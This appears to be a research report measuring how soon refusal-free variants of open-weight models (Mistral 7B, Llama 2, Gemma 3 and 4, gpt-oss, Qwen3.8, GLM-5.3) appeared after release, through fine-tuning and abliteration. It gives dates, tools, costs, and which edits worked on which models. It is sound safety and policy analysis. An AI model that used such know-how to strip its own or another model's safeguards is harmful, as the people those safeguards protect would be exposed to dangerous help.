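Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a bare link to a file-sharing download. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) dates the model to 27 September 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023) reported it as released that day. But 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* says the link was posted on a Tuesday, which was the 26th. Both dates may be correct, because late Tuesday evening in New York is already Wednesday in UTC. Counting from the 26th would add a day to every lag for Mistral 7B.

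The more awkward problem is that Mistral 7B Instruct, the chat version released alongside the pretrained weights, had few refusals to remove. Mistral AI's *Announcing Mistral 7B* describes it as a quick demonstration, fine-tuned on public datasets and without "any moderation mechanism". According to 404 Media, Mistral added that warning only after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, publicised the kind of answers the model gave. Röttger compiled 178 questions and answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model went along with many requests that other chatbots decline but refused some others, with no obvious pattern. Mistral did not claim to have trained the model to refuse, so its few refusals may have come from the public datasets.

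Calling Mistral's own Instruct model the first refusal-free variant of Mistral 7B would stretch the term, because Instruct still refused occasionally and the count covers what other people publish after a developer releases the weights. But the case for counting it, which would make the lag zero, is strong enough that Mistral 7B should be treated as weak evidence of how long safeguards last.

The first variant found from someone else is SynthIA. The repository of migtissera's *SynthIA-7B-v1.3* (2023) dates from 28 September, one day after the release, but that day's commit created a settings file and shows only that the repository existed. The weights must have been public by 29 September, the date of the compressed copy in TheBloke's *Synthia-7B-v1.3-GGUF* (2023). The lag was one or two days.

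The maker calls all the SynthIA models uncensored on the model card, which a redistributor reproduces in Hugging Face's *Synthia v1.3*. Featherless' *SynthIA-7B-v1.3 Overview* lists the pretrained Mistral 7B as the parent model. The plural "models" and the version number suggest that the maker had a working recipe before Mistral 7B existed and only had to switch the parent model.

Dolphin 2.0 is the better-known variant. Eric Hartford created the repository and uploaded the model on 2 October, five days after the release, according to the log of ehartford's *dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b* (2023). The repository has since moved to a different account, and Featherless' *dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b* (2023) lists it under a third, with the same date.

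Hartford explains in *Dolphin 2.0* that he filtered the training data to remove "alignment and bias", and he advises anyone who offers the model as a service to add their own safeguards first. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sponsored the training, so by autumn 2023 such variants no longer came only from hobbyists with one graphics card.

Mistral 7B's adoption lag is much less certain than its upload lag. Ollama shows about 1.3 million downloads for Dolphin on Mistral, but that figure covers versions 2.0 to 2.8, the last of which was built on later Mistral weights, so it doesn't show how many people used version 2.0. The next version, ehartford's *dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b* (2023), followed on 11 October and has 255 likes to 2.0's 131. If only 2.1 passed 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the adoption lag is 14 days. SynthIA has 140 likes, slightly more than Dolphin 2.0, and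 if it passed 10,000 downloads, the lag is one day. Likes are a poor substitute for downloads, however. Five days is a reasonable table entry, but the records are consistent with anything from one to 14.

### Why start from pretrained weights?

The habit came from the original Llama, which Meta released in February 2023 only in pretrained form, so anyone who wanted an assistant had to train one. Hobbyists did so that spring, and some objected to the refusals their models learned from the training conversations, many of which other chatbots had written. Removing those refusals from the data was simpler than removing them from a finished model. Ollama's post mentions Hartford's essay and a 13B variant he made from the original Llama before Llama 2 came out.

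By July, Hartford had already filtered the dataset that Sung took his conversations from, and the 70B variant's page names the same dataset. Sung had no data to collect and, as far as the record shows, no new method to invent. When a new parent model appeared, he needed only a copy of it and a graphics card for a day. This is why 19 hours of computing could make up so much of a two-day lag.

Pretrained weights also lacked the refusals that makers of refusal-free variants wanted to remove. Fine-tuning a chat model means overwriting refusals that the developer added on purpose, and the resulting model may still decline some requests or decline them erratically. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both came with pretrained weights, so nobody had to start from a chat model.

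Makers who started over lost the developer's own work on conversation. For Llama 2, Meta had used 27,540 written examples and about 1.4 million human comparisons between answers. Sung replaced all of it with one pass through a single dataset. For Llama 3, Meta reported more than 10 million human-annotated examples. The figures count different things and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Meta put more work into the later chat model. As developers did more of this work, makers lost more by throwing it away, and a method that kept the chat model and removed only the refusals became more attractive.

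### The move to altering chat models

That method, abliteration, grew out of research published in late April 2024, which covered a range of chat models. Hobbyists applied the idea to Llama 3's chat models within weeks. The date of the first such upload can't be narrowed to a day without its commit log. Makers also kept fine-tuning pretrained models on conversations with the refusals filtered out, but abliteration needed neither pretrained weights nor filtered conversations, and it left most of the developer's conversational training in place.

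The researchers published their findings on 27 April 2024, nine days after Llama 3 came out, so anyone who relied on those findings could not have produced an edited Llama 3 in under nine days. The method was already available when Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out. The shortest possible lag for edited chat models therefore fell from nine days to almost nothing between April and June, even if nobody worked any faster. People who fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 did not have to wait for the findings, and could in principle have matched the one-day lags of 2023.

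Once someone dates the first variants of the 2024 models, we will also need to know how each was made. A one-day lag for Llama 3 would almost certainly mean fine-tuning. A one-day lag for Llama 3.1 could mean either fine-tuning or that someone had undone Meta's refusal training in a day. If the series counted only variants made from finished chat models, Sung's and SynthIA's 2023 entries would both drop out. Luna, whose parent model is unstated, would be the only possible early entry, and the 2023 record might well be blank.

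## How long has it taken in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026, the first refusal-free variant appeared one to four days after release in the cases that have a date. Each was an abliteration of a finished chat model, so these lags measure how quickly someone undid a developer's refusal training. The short lags of 2023 mostly don't measure that, because Sung and the maker of SynthIA started from pretrained weights that had no refusals to remove.

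The evidence is limited, though, because only five of the eight releases have a dated first variant. Only gpt-oss has download figures good enough to show which variant people went on to use.

| Model | Weights public | First variant found | Upload lag | First widely used variant | Adoption lag | Method | Record relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 16 March 2025 | 4 days, provisional | | | Abliteration | Release: developer's announcement. Variant: hosting company's listing |
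| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | | | | | | Release: developer's announcement |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | | | | | | Release: developer's announcement |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 day (0–2) | 6 August 2025 | 1 day | Abliteration | Release: model card. Variant: creation date and dated copy |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 5 April 2026 | 3 days, provisional | | | Abliteration | Release: secondary report. Variant: hosting company's listing |
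| Gemma 4 12B | 3 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 1 day, provisional | | | Abliteration | Release: a variant's model card. Variant: hosting company's listing |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 1 day (0–2), provisional | | | Abliteration | Release: developer's news log. Variant: one company's blog |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | | | | | | Release: month only |

As in the earlier table, an empty cell marks a missing date. A provisional lag rests on a single listing or report. Three of the provisional lags use dates from Featherless, which seem to follow the hub's creation dates. The weights may have arrived later, in which case those lags are too short. A lag could also be too long if there was an earlier variant that nobody has found.

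### Gemma 3

Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025. The first variants found, mlabonne's 27B and 12B models, are both dated 16 March, four days later, in Featherless' *mlabonne/gemma-3-27b-it-abliterated* (2025) and Featherless' *mlabonne/gemma-3-12b-it-abliterated* (2025). mlabonne called the work experimental and aimed for a model that accepts more than 90 per cent of requests.

The maker also found Gemma 3 more resistant to abliteration than Qwen 2.5, which may explain some of the four days. Another reason may be that people make these variants in their spare time. The Gemma 3 variant appeared on a Sunday, and so did the first dated variant of Gemma 4, which was released on a Thursday a year later. Two cases can't establish this, though, and the first gpt-oss variant appeared on a Wednesday.

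A second producer, huihui-ai, followed soon after. The 10a Labs survey counts 192 original models from this account, repackaged about 1,800 times by others. Featherless' *huihui-ai/gemma-3-1b-it-abliterated* (2025) dates huihui-ai's smallest Gemma 3 variant to 17 March, and Featherless' *huihui-ai/gemma-3-27b-it-abliterated* (2025) dates its largest to 31 March. Users who relied on huihui-ai therefore waited 5 days for a 1B model and 19 days for a 27B one. The lag in the table is the shortest wait for any size from any producer, and many users will have waited longer.

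The adoption lag is missing because the series has no Hugging Face download total for any of these repositories. Ollama counts 85,400 downloads for *huihui_ai/gemma3-abliterated* across 16 builds, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. That averages about 5,300 per build, below the 10,000 threshold. Downloads are rarely spread evenly, though, and the default 4B build has probably passed the threshold, but its upload date is unknown. If mlabonne's variants also passed 10,000, the adoption lag is four days.

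### Two blanks from April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Scout on 5 April 2025. It has 109 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them for each token, and is within the size limit for this series. No listing, log or copy gives a date for a refusal-free variant.

The search found no dated refusal-free variant of Scout, which could mean that Scout went a long time without one. Producers in the 10a Labs survey concentrate on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which make up 41 per cent of all entries. Scout is more than thirteen times the size of the largest of those, so fewer people could work on it and fewer would want the result. But failing to find a dated variant doesn't establish a long lag, as a record showing that the first one took two months would.

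The blank for Qwen3, released by Alibaba on 29 April 2025, is almost certainly due to missing records. 10a Labs found that Chinese models supplied 55 per cent of new uncensored production in the second quarter of 2025, up from 1 per cent at the start of 2024, and that the Qwen family accounts for 80 per cent of the Chinese-origin entries in the whole survey. Qwen3 was available for the last two months of that quarter. Some of the quarter's Qwen variants must have come from older models, but it would be odd if none came from Qwen3.

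The closest available evidence of a date is on Hugging Face, which lists two small Qwen3 variants that a group called Jinx last updated on 12 August 2025. A refusal-free Qwen3 therefore existed no later than 105 days after the release. This is only an upper bound, and using it as the lag would make Qwen3 the slowest case in the series only because the first variant's date is missing.

### gpt-oss: fast, but did it work?

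OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, the date on its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both sizes are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI published no pretrained version of either, so anybody who wanted a refusal-free gpt-oss had to start from weights trained to refuse. The quickest variants of 2023 had started from pretrained models.

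The first variant, an abliterated 20B model from huihui-ai, appeared the next day anyway. PromptLayer's catalogue entry *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated* gives its creation date as 6 August. The repository could have been empty that day, but PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* shows that another producer, DavidAU, opened a repository for a compressed copy on 7 August and named huihui-ai's model as the parent. Unless both repositories were empty when they were opened, the variant was public by the 7th, so the lag is one day, or two at most.

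(The parent that huihui-ai named was a copy of gpt-oss that a different account had converted to another number format. A search limited to models that name OpenAI's own repository as their parent would have missed the first variant.)

This is also the most certain adoption lag in the series. PromptLayer lists 37,000 downloads for huihui-ai's variant, DEV.co's *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated* lists 40,000, and the compressed copy has 52,000 on its own page. Catalogues that reproduce the hub's figures sometimes show the last month's downloads instead of the all-time total, but that would only understate the total, so the variant has passed 10,000 either way.

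Its quality is much less certain. By 18 August a user, Johjdjsjdbdis, had told a producer on Hugging Face, in *Will there be an uncensored fine-tune*, that the altered versions of gpt-oss no longer let people choose how much the model reasons. The producer replied that GPT models are "the most censored ones" and extremely hard to alter without damaging their coherence. This is one exchange between enthusiasts, and neither published a test.

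A gpt-oss variant on the hosting service FriendliAI has published test results but no date. It refused 58 of 100 test requests, while the original refused all 100. Its maker also measured a KL divergence of 0.96, which shows how far the variant's word-by-word predictions had drifted from the original's. Identical models would score zero, and two Gemma 4 variants discussed below score under 0.05. If the makers measured in the same way, the gpt-oss variant was more damaged than the Gemma ones and far more inclined to refuse.

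Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, took a different route. He released a version of the 20B model with the reasoning behaviour removed, to try to recover something like the pretrained model that OpenAI had not released. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reported it less than two weeks after OpenAI's release and described its answers as more uncensored. It is arguable whether Morris's model counts as a refusal-free variant, since he mainly aimed to undo the reasoning training, but it came too late to affect the lag.

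*Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) made the strongest claim, presenting a family of altered open-weight models that, according to their developers, answer every query and keep the original's ability to reason and follow instructions. Zhao and Dong offered the models to researchers because AI companies use such models internally to find failures in their safety training, and outsiders had none. By mid-September 2025 the group's version of gpt-oss-20b had 57,200 downloads on its Hugging Face page. The page doesn't give the date of the first upload.

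The lag for gpt-oss is one day if the first deliberate attempt counts. If only a version whose makers claimed complete compliance without damage counts, the lag ends sometime in the following six weeks. The table uses one day because the definition of upload lag includes rushed experiments, and the 2023 entries weren't tested for quality either.

### Gemma 4 and the ninety-minute claim

The shortest time claimed in this period is for Gemma 4, which Google released on 2 April 2026. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated abliteration tool Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed the model's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. The Irish Times carried the report in late May, more than seven weeks after the release, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

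Weidmann is describing his own work with his own tool, and no hub record of an upload from those 90 minutes has turned up. His claim isn't implausible, though. In the same article, the newspaper's journalists used Heretic to strip Llama 3.3 of its refusals in under ten minutes, and Google didn't dispute the general point, calling abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". But a variant counts here only once it is published. The journalists timed only the process, on a model that had been out for well over a year, so their test doesn't show how soon after a release a variant appears.

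Some people online similarly claim that several producers released variants "within hours" of Gemma 4, again without giving any upload times. There is also a more specific claim, attributed to a hosting company's listing, that one 31B variant appeared on 3 April, which would be a lag of one day. No listing, commit log or copy confirms that date, so it is not in the table.

The earliest recorded variant is another 31B model, which Featherless' *wangzhang/gemma-4-31B-it-abliterated* (2026) dates to 5 April. Its maker reports that it refused 7 of 100 test requests, compared with 99 for the original. A variant of the 26B version, a mixture-of-experts model, followed two days later and still refused 11 of 100 requests, according to Featherless' *llmfan46/gemma-4-26B-A4B-it-uncensored-heretic* (2026).

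The best reason to think three days is too long is a huihui-ai model. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Huihui-gemma-4-31B-it-abliterated-v2* (2026) is dated 11 April, and a second version normally follows a first, which would have appeared between 2 and 11 April, possibly before the 5th. At least three producers were at work in those nine days, and one claimed to have finished on the first afternoon, so the true upload lag could easily be zero or one day, though the records support only three days.

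Google added a 12B model to the Gemma 4 family on 3 June 2026, according to a second-hand source, the model card of a variant (Hugging Face's *gemma 4 12B it uncensored*). Featherless' *igorls/gemma-4-12B-it-heretic-v1* (2026) lists a variant dated 4 June that refused none of 100 requests. The lag was one day, but producers had already been altering related models for two months, though the card describes a somewhat different architecture for the 12B model. It counts as a separate entry because its weights were new, but it is less independent of the April release than gpt-oss is.

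### Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B has a provisional upload lag of one day, from 14 to 15 August 2026, once the conflicting dates are reconciled. EnGenious counted 4,285 downloads and 257 likes for its first variant by 17 August, two days after the upload. At that pace the variant would have passed 10,000 downloads within the week, giving Qwen3.8-27B an adoption lag of one day as well. The adoption-lag cell is empty because nobody has recorded the later total, and interest in a new model often falls sharply after the first few days.

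EnGenious also says that by the 17th the model's safeguards had become optional in at least three independently maintained forms. One of the three is a package of prompts that leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't a variant by the definitions used here. Another is a version in a compressed format, which may be only a copy of the first variant. The weekend therefore produced one refusal-free variant for certain and perhaps two.

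### Refusals that return when the model reasons

Chat models in 2023 could only answer directly, so the maker of a variant could test it by sending it a list of harmful requests and counting the refusals. Reasoning models are harder to test because many can answer either directly or after written reasoning, and a variant that never refuses in the first mode may still refuse in the second. An edit that stops the model from opening its answer with an apology doesn't necessarily prevent a refusal after long reasoning that identifies the request as harmful.

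The uploader of the first refusal-free variant of Qwen3.8-27B tested it with reasoning on and off, and EnGenious reproduces the figures. With reasoning off, refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests fell from 64–99 per cent to 0–6 per cent. With reasoning on, the variant refused 1.7 per cent of the time. Its general ability stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original model's. If these results are right, the edit worked in both modes within a day of the model's release.

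Another variant of the same model did less well. MindStudio reports that the model's own reasoning can bring refusals back even after the edit. The variant's makers claim a refusal rate of zero, but only on a sample of 52 requests, and they released it before they had finished testing it on a set of 842. That result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The first Gemma 4 12B variant has a similar limit. Its maker reports no refusals in 100 requests but intends the model for use with reasoning off, and the listing has no figure for refusals with reasoning on. If a variant had to stop refusing in both modes to count, there would be no evidence for that model's one-day lag.

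Refusal counts can also make a model look more or less restricted than it is, because many makers count refusals by searching the output for typical phrases. On the Hugging Face card for the 12B model, the search flagged 13 of 686 answers, and the maker judged 12 of them to be false alarms, such as a remark about being an AI followed by a full answer. Such a search would also count a reply that neither refuses nor helps as a success.

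Makers also tend to report higher compliance than the 80.0 per cent average in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Those quoted above report between 89 and 100 per cent, except the one whose gpt-oss variant still refused most of the time. The gap may only reflect different prompts, but makers choose their own tests and have an interest in scoring well.

None of this changes the dates in the table, since the upload lag counts incomplete removals too. If the 2026 variants had to pass a test with reasoning on while the 2023 variants only had to carry the word "uncensored", recent lags would look longer only because the test was stricter. But the reasoning problem does change what a one-day lag means, since for a 2026 model it may be the time to a variant that complies only in one mode.

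### Which version sets the date?

Makers often fix a poor first attempt, and the fix can arrive weeks later. The second version of huihui-ai's gpt-oss variant, for example, is dated 27 September 2025, 53 days after OpenAI's release (Featherless, *huihui-ai/Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-mxfp4-abliterated-v2*, 2025). MindStudio describes a Qwen3.8-27B variant whose makers report that the first version scored 81.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the second 86.3, against 85.3 for the original model. The first version was refusal-free but noticeably worse than Alibaba's model.

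A later correction doesn't change the upload lag, because the first variant was already public. The only exception would be a first upload that nobody could load, since it wouldn't be a working variant.

The adoption lag is harder to measure, and the measurement depends on where the maker puts the correction. If the new version goes into its own repository, each version has a separate date and download count, and the earliest one above 10,000 downloads sets the lag. If the maker overwrites the old files, the counter combines downloads of both versions. This happened with Gemma 3. On the card for *huihui-ai/gemma-3-4b-it-abliterated*, huihui-ai calls the method "crude", says it processed only the text part of the model, and asks users to download again because new versions have come out. The repository's download total couldn't show how many people had used the March 2025 version.

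If a maker overwrites files and no commit log or weekly download history separates the versions, the adoption lag should be given as a range from the first upload to the last replacement. For gpt-oss, huihui-ai last changed the original repository on 27 September, the same day the second version was listed. That change may have only added a line to the description. If it replaced the weights, some of the 37,000 to 40,000 downloads were of a corrected model, and the lag could be anywhere from 1 to 53 days.

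DavidAU opened the compressed copy's repository on 7 August, weeks before any second version existed, and it has 52,000 downloads of its own. Unless DavidAU also swapped those files later, the early version was itself popular despite its flaws, and the one-day figure stands.

### The most recent releases

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and the series has no dated variant for it. The series also has no entry for any release from October to December 2026. These recent gaps are hard to interpret because catalogues take time to pick up new variants, and a model that has been out for a few weeks has had little time to gather the copies and reports needed to date a variant. Any of these releases may have had a refusal-free variant within a day.

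EnGenious claims that someone always publishes an abliterated version of a strong open-weight model, usually within a week. All five dated cases fit that timing, but they can't show that it always happens, because they include only models that someone altered. They are also likely to be the quicker cases, because producers start with popular models that run on ordinary hardware, and those models attract the copies, catalogue entries and blog posts needed to recover a date.

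The five dated lags are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4 days, with a median of 1 day. The lags for Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 and Muse Glimmer are missing, but even long ones would raise the median by only a few days. If each were 30 days, which is very unlikely for Qwen3, the median of all eight would be 3.5 days.

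## Do size, architecture or stronger safety training slow removal?

The models with dated lags of one to four days all have 31 billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot puts in the three-trillion class, is nearly a hundred times that size. The short lags could reflect how easy the smaller models were to modify. A developer might slow removal with a model too big for people's hardware, a design their software can't handle, or refusal training that survives editing.

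Size, architecture and stronger safety training can all make removal take more effort or leave it less complete, but nobody has shown that any of them delays it by more than a few weeks. The longest lag on record, about 20 months, was for a model whose refusals turned out to be easy to remove.

### Models above 150 billion parameters

| Model | Weights public | First refusal-free upload | Nearest evidence | Record relied on |
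|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | | | Release: licence |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | | Version without political censorship, 18 February 2025 | Both companies' announcements |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | | Laboratory removal, reported July 2026 | Release: developer's announcement |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By July 2026 | | | AISI's tests of the model |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | | | Release: press report |
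| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026, planned | | Hosted version without refusals, September 2026 | Release: press report of the developer's plan |
| Mistral Large 4 | 27 October 2026, planned | | | Release: press report |

These records are not enough to calculate an upload lag for any of the seven models. Some of the models probably have refusal-free variants on Hugging Face, but the series has no commit log, dated copy or listing for any of those variants. Such records are also scarcer for models this large, because redistributors compress models mainly so that people can run them at home, and hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model at home even after compression.

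Two of the release dates are only plans. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. That implies a release on 28 August, and Kumari also puts it in August. The weights of Mistral Large 4 were due on 27 October, but the series has no confirmation that they were released.

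GLM-5.3 comes closest to having a dated variant. A commercial service was offering a version without refusals in September, and Anthropic reported on 29 September that it had made one for its own tests. Neither ends the upload lag, because the service's customers use the model on the company's servers and Anthropic's copy was an experiment. If the weights came out on 28 August as scheduled, somebody still removed the refusals within 33 days.

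For Kimi K2, there is only a laboratory result. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reported removal experiments on the trillion-parameter model almost a year after its release. The experiments show that removal is feasible at this scale, but not how soon after release anyone could have done it.

#### Political censorship is a separate case

Perplexity, an AI search company, published R1 1776, a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1, on 18 February 2025, 29 days after DeepSeek released the original. It doesn't count as a refusal-free variant here because Perplexity trained it to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, whereas this report uses "refusal training" to mean teaching a model to decline harmful requests, such as helping someone build a weapon. A model can discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests freely and still decline such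 requests.

Makers use "uncensored" for both politically uncensored models and refusal-free ones, so the two are easily confused. A name search that accepted R1 1776, a company's politically uncensored model, as the first refusal-free variant of DeepSeek-R1 would give a misleading lag of 29 days. A company can release a politically uncensored model under its own name, while most of the refusal-free variants dated so far come from individuals and small accounts.

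R1 1776 suggests that size need not slow removal much. A company retrained a 671-billion-parameter model and published the result within a month of the original's release, and it must have spent some of that time choosing topics and collecting answers.

#### Large and small models of the same family

Comparisons within model families are mixed on whether size slows removal. Llama 2's 7B model had a refusal-free variant within a day or two, while the earliest record of a 70B variant is from 16 days after release. For Gemma 3, huihui-ai's 27B variant came two weeks after its 1B variant, but mlabonne had uploaded 12B and 27B variants on the same day, so the larger size didn't slow everyone.

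The best size comparison would be Qwen3.8, whose 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship came out two days before the 27B model, but nobody has dated a refusal-free variant of the flagship. Llama 3.1 doesn't allow a comparison either, because the series has no dates for its 8B and 70B variants to compare with the 405B.

### The cost of altering and the cost of running

Size could slow removal by making a model expensive to alter, or it could make the altered model too expensive to use. These costs differ a great deal, and Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 gives the best figures for the cost of altering a model.

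Abliterating the model took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours and $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered model refused about 3 per cent and 2 per cent of requests in two standard sets of harmful prompts, and 12 per cent in a third. It matched the original on tests of scientific ability and scored a few per cent lower on some cyber tests.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a single refusal rate of 6 per cent after the edit, which matches the average of those three results, and 14 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model of the same generation. The larger model therefore lost more of its refusals in this test.

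Anthropic sells closed models and has been calling for regulation, so it has an interest in showing that other companies' safeguards can be removed. That is a reason for some caution about the refusal rates, but less of a reason to doubt the cost, since a lower figure would have better supported its argument.

Removing refusals from small models costs little. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) altered models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, each on a single accelerator. The search for a good edit took a median of 18 minutes with simpler methods and 81 minutes with a heavier one. Anthropic's 2,200 hours are about 1,600 times the longer median, though this ratio is rough because the two jobs used different procedures and Anthropic's total may include failed attempts. At the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's figures, the 81-minute search would cost less than $3.

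The added delay depends on how much hardware the maker can rent. If the work divides evenly, 2,200 GPU-hours take about a day and a half on 64 accelerators and eleven and a half days on eight. So size might add a week or two for a small group and almost nothing for a company. Hobbyists with one graphics card, who determined how soon Llama 2 had a refusal-free variant, can't do the work at this size.

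Size doesn't seem to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. Young cites an earlier study that applied one method to 24 open models and found that susceptibility varied but did not depend on size. The strongest predictors were how the developer had done the safety training and built the model.

Altering a model is a one-off expense, but running it costs money every hour. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which at $2 an hour each would cost $128 an hour, or roughly $3,100 a day. After a day and a half, the bill would exceed what Anthropic spent on altering GLM-5.3. Mixture-of-experts designs help only partly. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each piece of text, which cuts the computing, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory.

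Tom's Hardware counters Anthropic's warning by arguing that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. That is true for an individual who downloads the file.

### Hosted services

A hosted service spreads the cost across its customers. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a company that offers open-weight models with their safeguards removed, including a modified GLM-5.3. Customers reach the models through a browser or an API, so they can use ones too large to run at home without owning accelerators or knowing how to remove refusals.

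The company presents the service as a tool for security testing, and its co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up. Some cybersecurity firms told TechCrunch that such models are useful for advanced tests, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Critics expect people to use the service for harm. Customers can add their own moderation, and the company says it is working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks when the article appeared.

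Hosting also restores some of the control that publishing the weights gives up, because a host can ban customers or shut down, and a government can pressure it. This host has chosen to use little of that control so far, but others could use more.

Services like this also make removal harder to measure. The upload lag assumes that makers publish their variants, but a company that sells access to an altered model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Its customers could be using a refusal-free version of a very large model while Hugging Face hosted no variant. The adoption lag is even less reliable, because an organisation that can run Kimi K3 may download a variant once and serve thousands of people from that copy. A heavily used variant could therefore stay far below 10,000 downloads.

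### Does the design of the model matter?

Mixture-of-experts models don't show a consistent delay. The first variant of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which uses this design, appeared a day after release. For Gemma 4, the first recorded variant of the conventional 31B model is dated two days before that of the 26B mixture-of-experts model, but different people made them, so the gap is weak evidence that the design slowed removal. This report has no dates for the first variants of Mixtral and Llama 4 Scout.

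At the largest sizes, the effect of architecture is hard to separate from the effect of size. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models and Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, but their removal times can't be compared without dates for their first refusal-free variants.

Modified variants of reasoning models have also appeared quickly, one day after release for both gpt-oss and Qwen3.8-27B, though variants made that soon may have had their refusals only partially removed.

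A new architecture could also delay removal because existing tools may not support it, and people can't alter or even run a model until their tools can load it. Young found that one removal toolkit did not support Qwen3.5-4B, but other people had already published refusal-free derivatives of that model.

Qwen3.8-27B is the more telling example because, unlike most earlier models, it mixes two kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. It still had a refusal-free variant within a day. But Qwen3.5-4B, whose repository dates from February 2026, has the same mixture, so toolmakers had about six months to adapt before the August release.

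This suggests that missing software support delays refusal removal for the first model of a new design but not for its successors. Testing this would require dated variants of both the first and second models, and the record contains no such pair. Developers can also prevent the delay by arranging support before release. According to Young, Google created the repository for Gemma 4 31B on 11 March 2026, although its public history starts on 2 April. Google therefore had at least three weeks to prepare third-party software for the model.

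A model's design can also make a particular removal method less effective. The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's comparison rescale the output of each layer, which leaves part of the refusal signal in place after a simple edit. When Young corrected for this, refusals fell by 3 to 20 percentage points on all four models, but two of them became much less capable.

The simplest edit did worst on Gemma 4 31B, which refused 89.3 per cent of harmful requests before the edit and 90.1 per cent after it. With the heavier method, it refused only 0.6 per cent. A maker who tried only the simplest edit would have concluded that Gemma 4 resists removal. Going by Young's median times, trying all four methods would take a little over two hours on one accelerator. An awkward design might therefore delay an experienced maker by an afternoon, and it could delay someone who knows only one method much longer.

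### What tamper-resistance tests found

Developers can also train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove, but resistance to manipulative prompts is poor evidence that this training has worked. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate with prompts than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. In the same assessment, CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards even if those safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

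TamperBench is an open-source tool that tests a model's resistance to tampering by simulating a range of attacks on its safeguards in a standard way. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, used it on 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, concludes that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a model stays safe when someone is determined to modify it.

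A result of 21 out of 21 makes it unlikely that a current model is immune, but it doesn't show how hard each removal was or how long it took. A model that took a skilled team a month would count the same as one that took ten minutes, though only the first would have a long upload lag.

Some defences have done better in the laboratory. Young's review of earlier work describes one that cut the success rate of a refusal-removing attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 53 to 10 per cent, and another that cut a different attack from 88.7 to 18 per cent. But defences designed to withstand fine-tuning did badly against editing. When researchers edited defended copies of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the best of 96 attempts, 79 to 98 per cent of their attacks succeeded, compared with 99 per cent on the undefended model. A defence that stops a single attempt may still fail against repeated attempts,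 which take little computing power on a small model.

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its controls, which is the closest thing to a trial of stronger controls on a real release. About a month after the planned release date, Anthropic reported that the copy it had altered refused 6 per cent of harmful requests. Nobody has published a test of the version from before the delay, so the extra work may have made refusals harder to remove, though not enough to withstand Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours, or it may have made no difference.

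#### Safety from the start of training

Another approach is to build safety into pretraining, so that it depends less on refusals added at the end. Developers filter unsafe material out of the training text, rewrite some of it as cautionary or educational text, tag harmful passages, and include dialogues that show refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7B model trained on different combinations of these ingredients, along with four ordinary open models. It tested all ten on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after applying one simple edit to each model.

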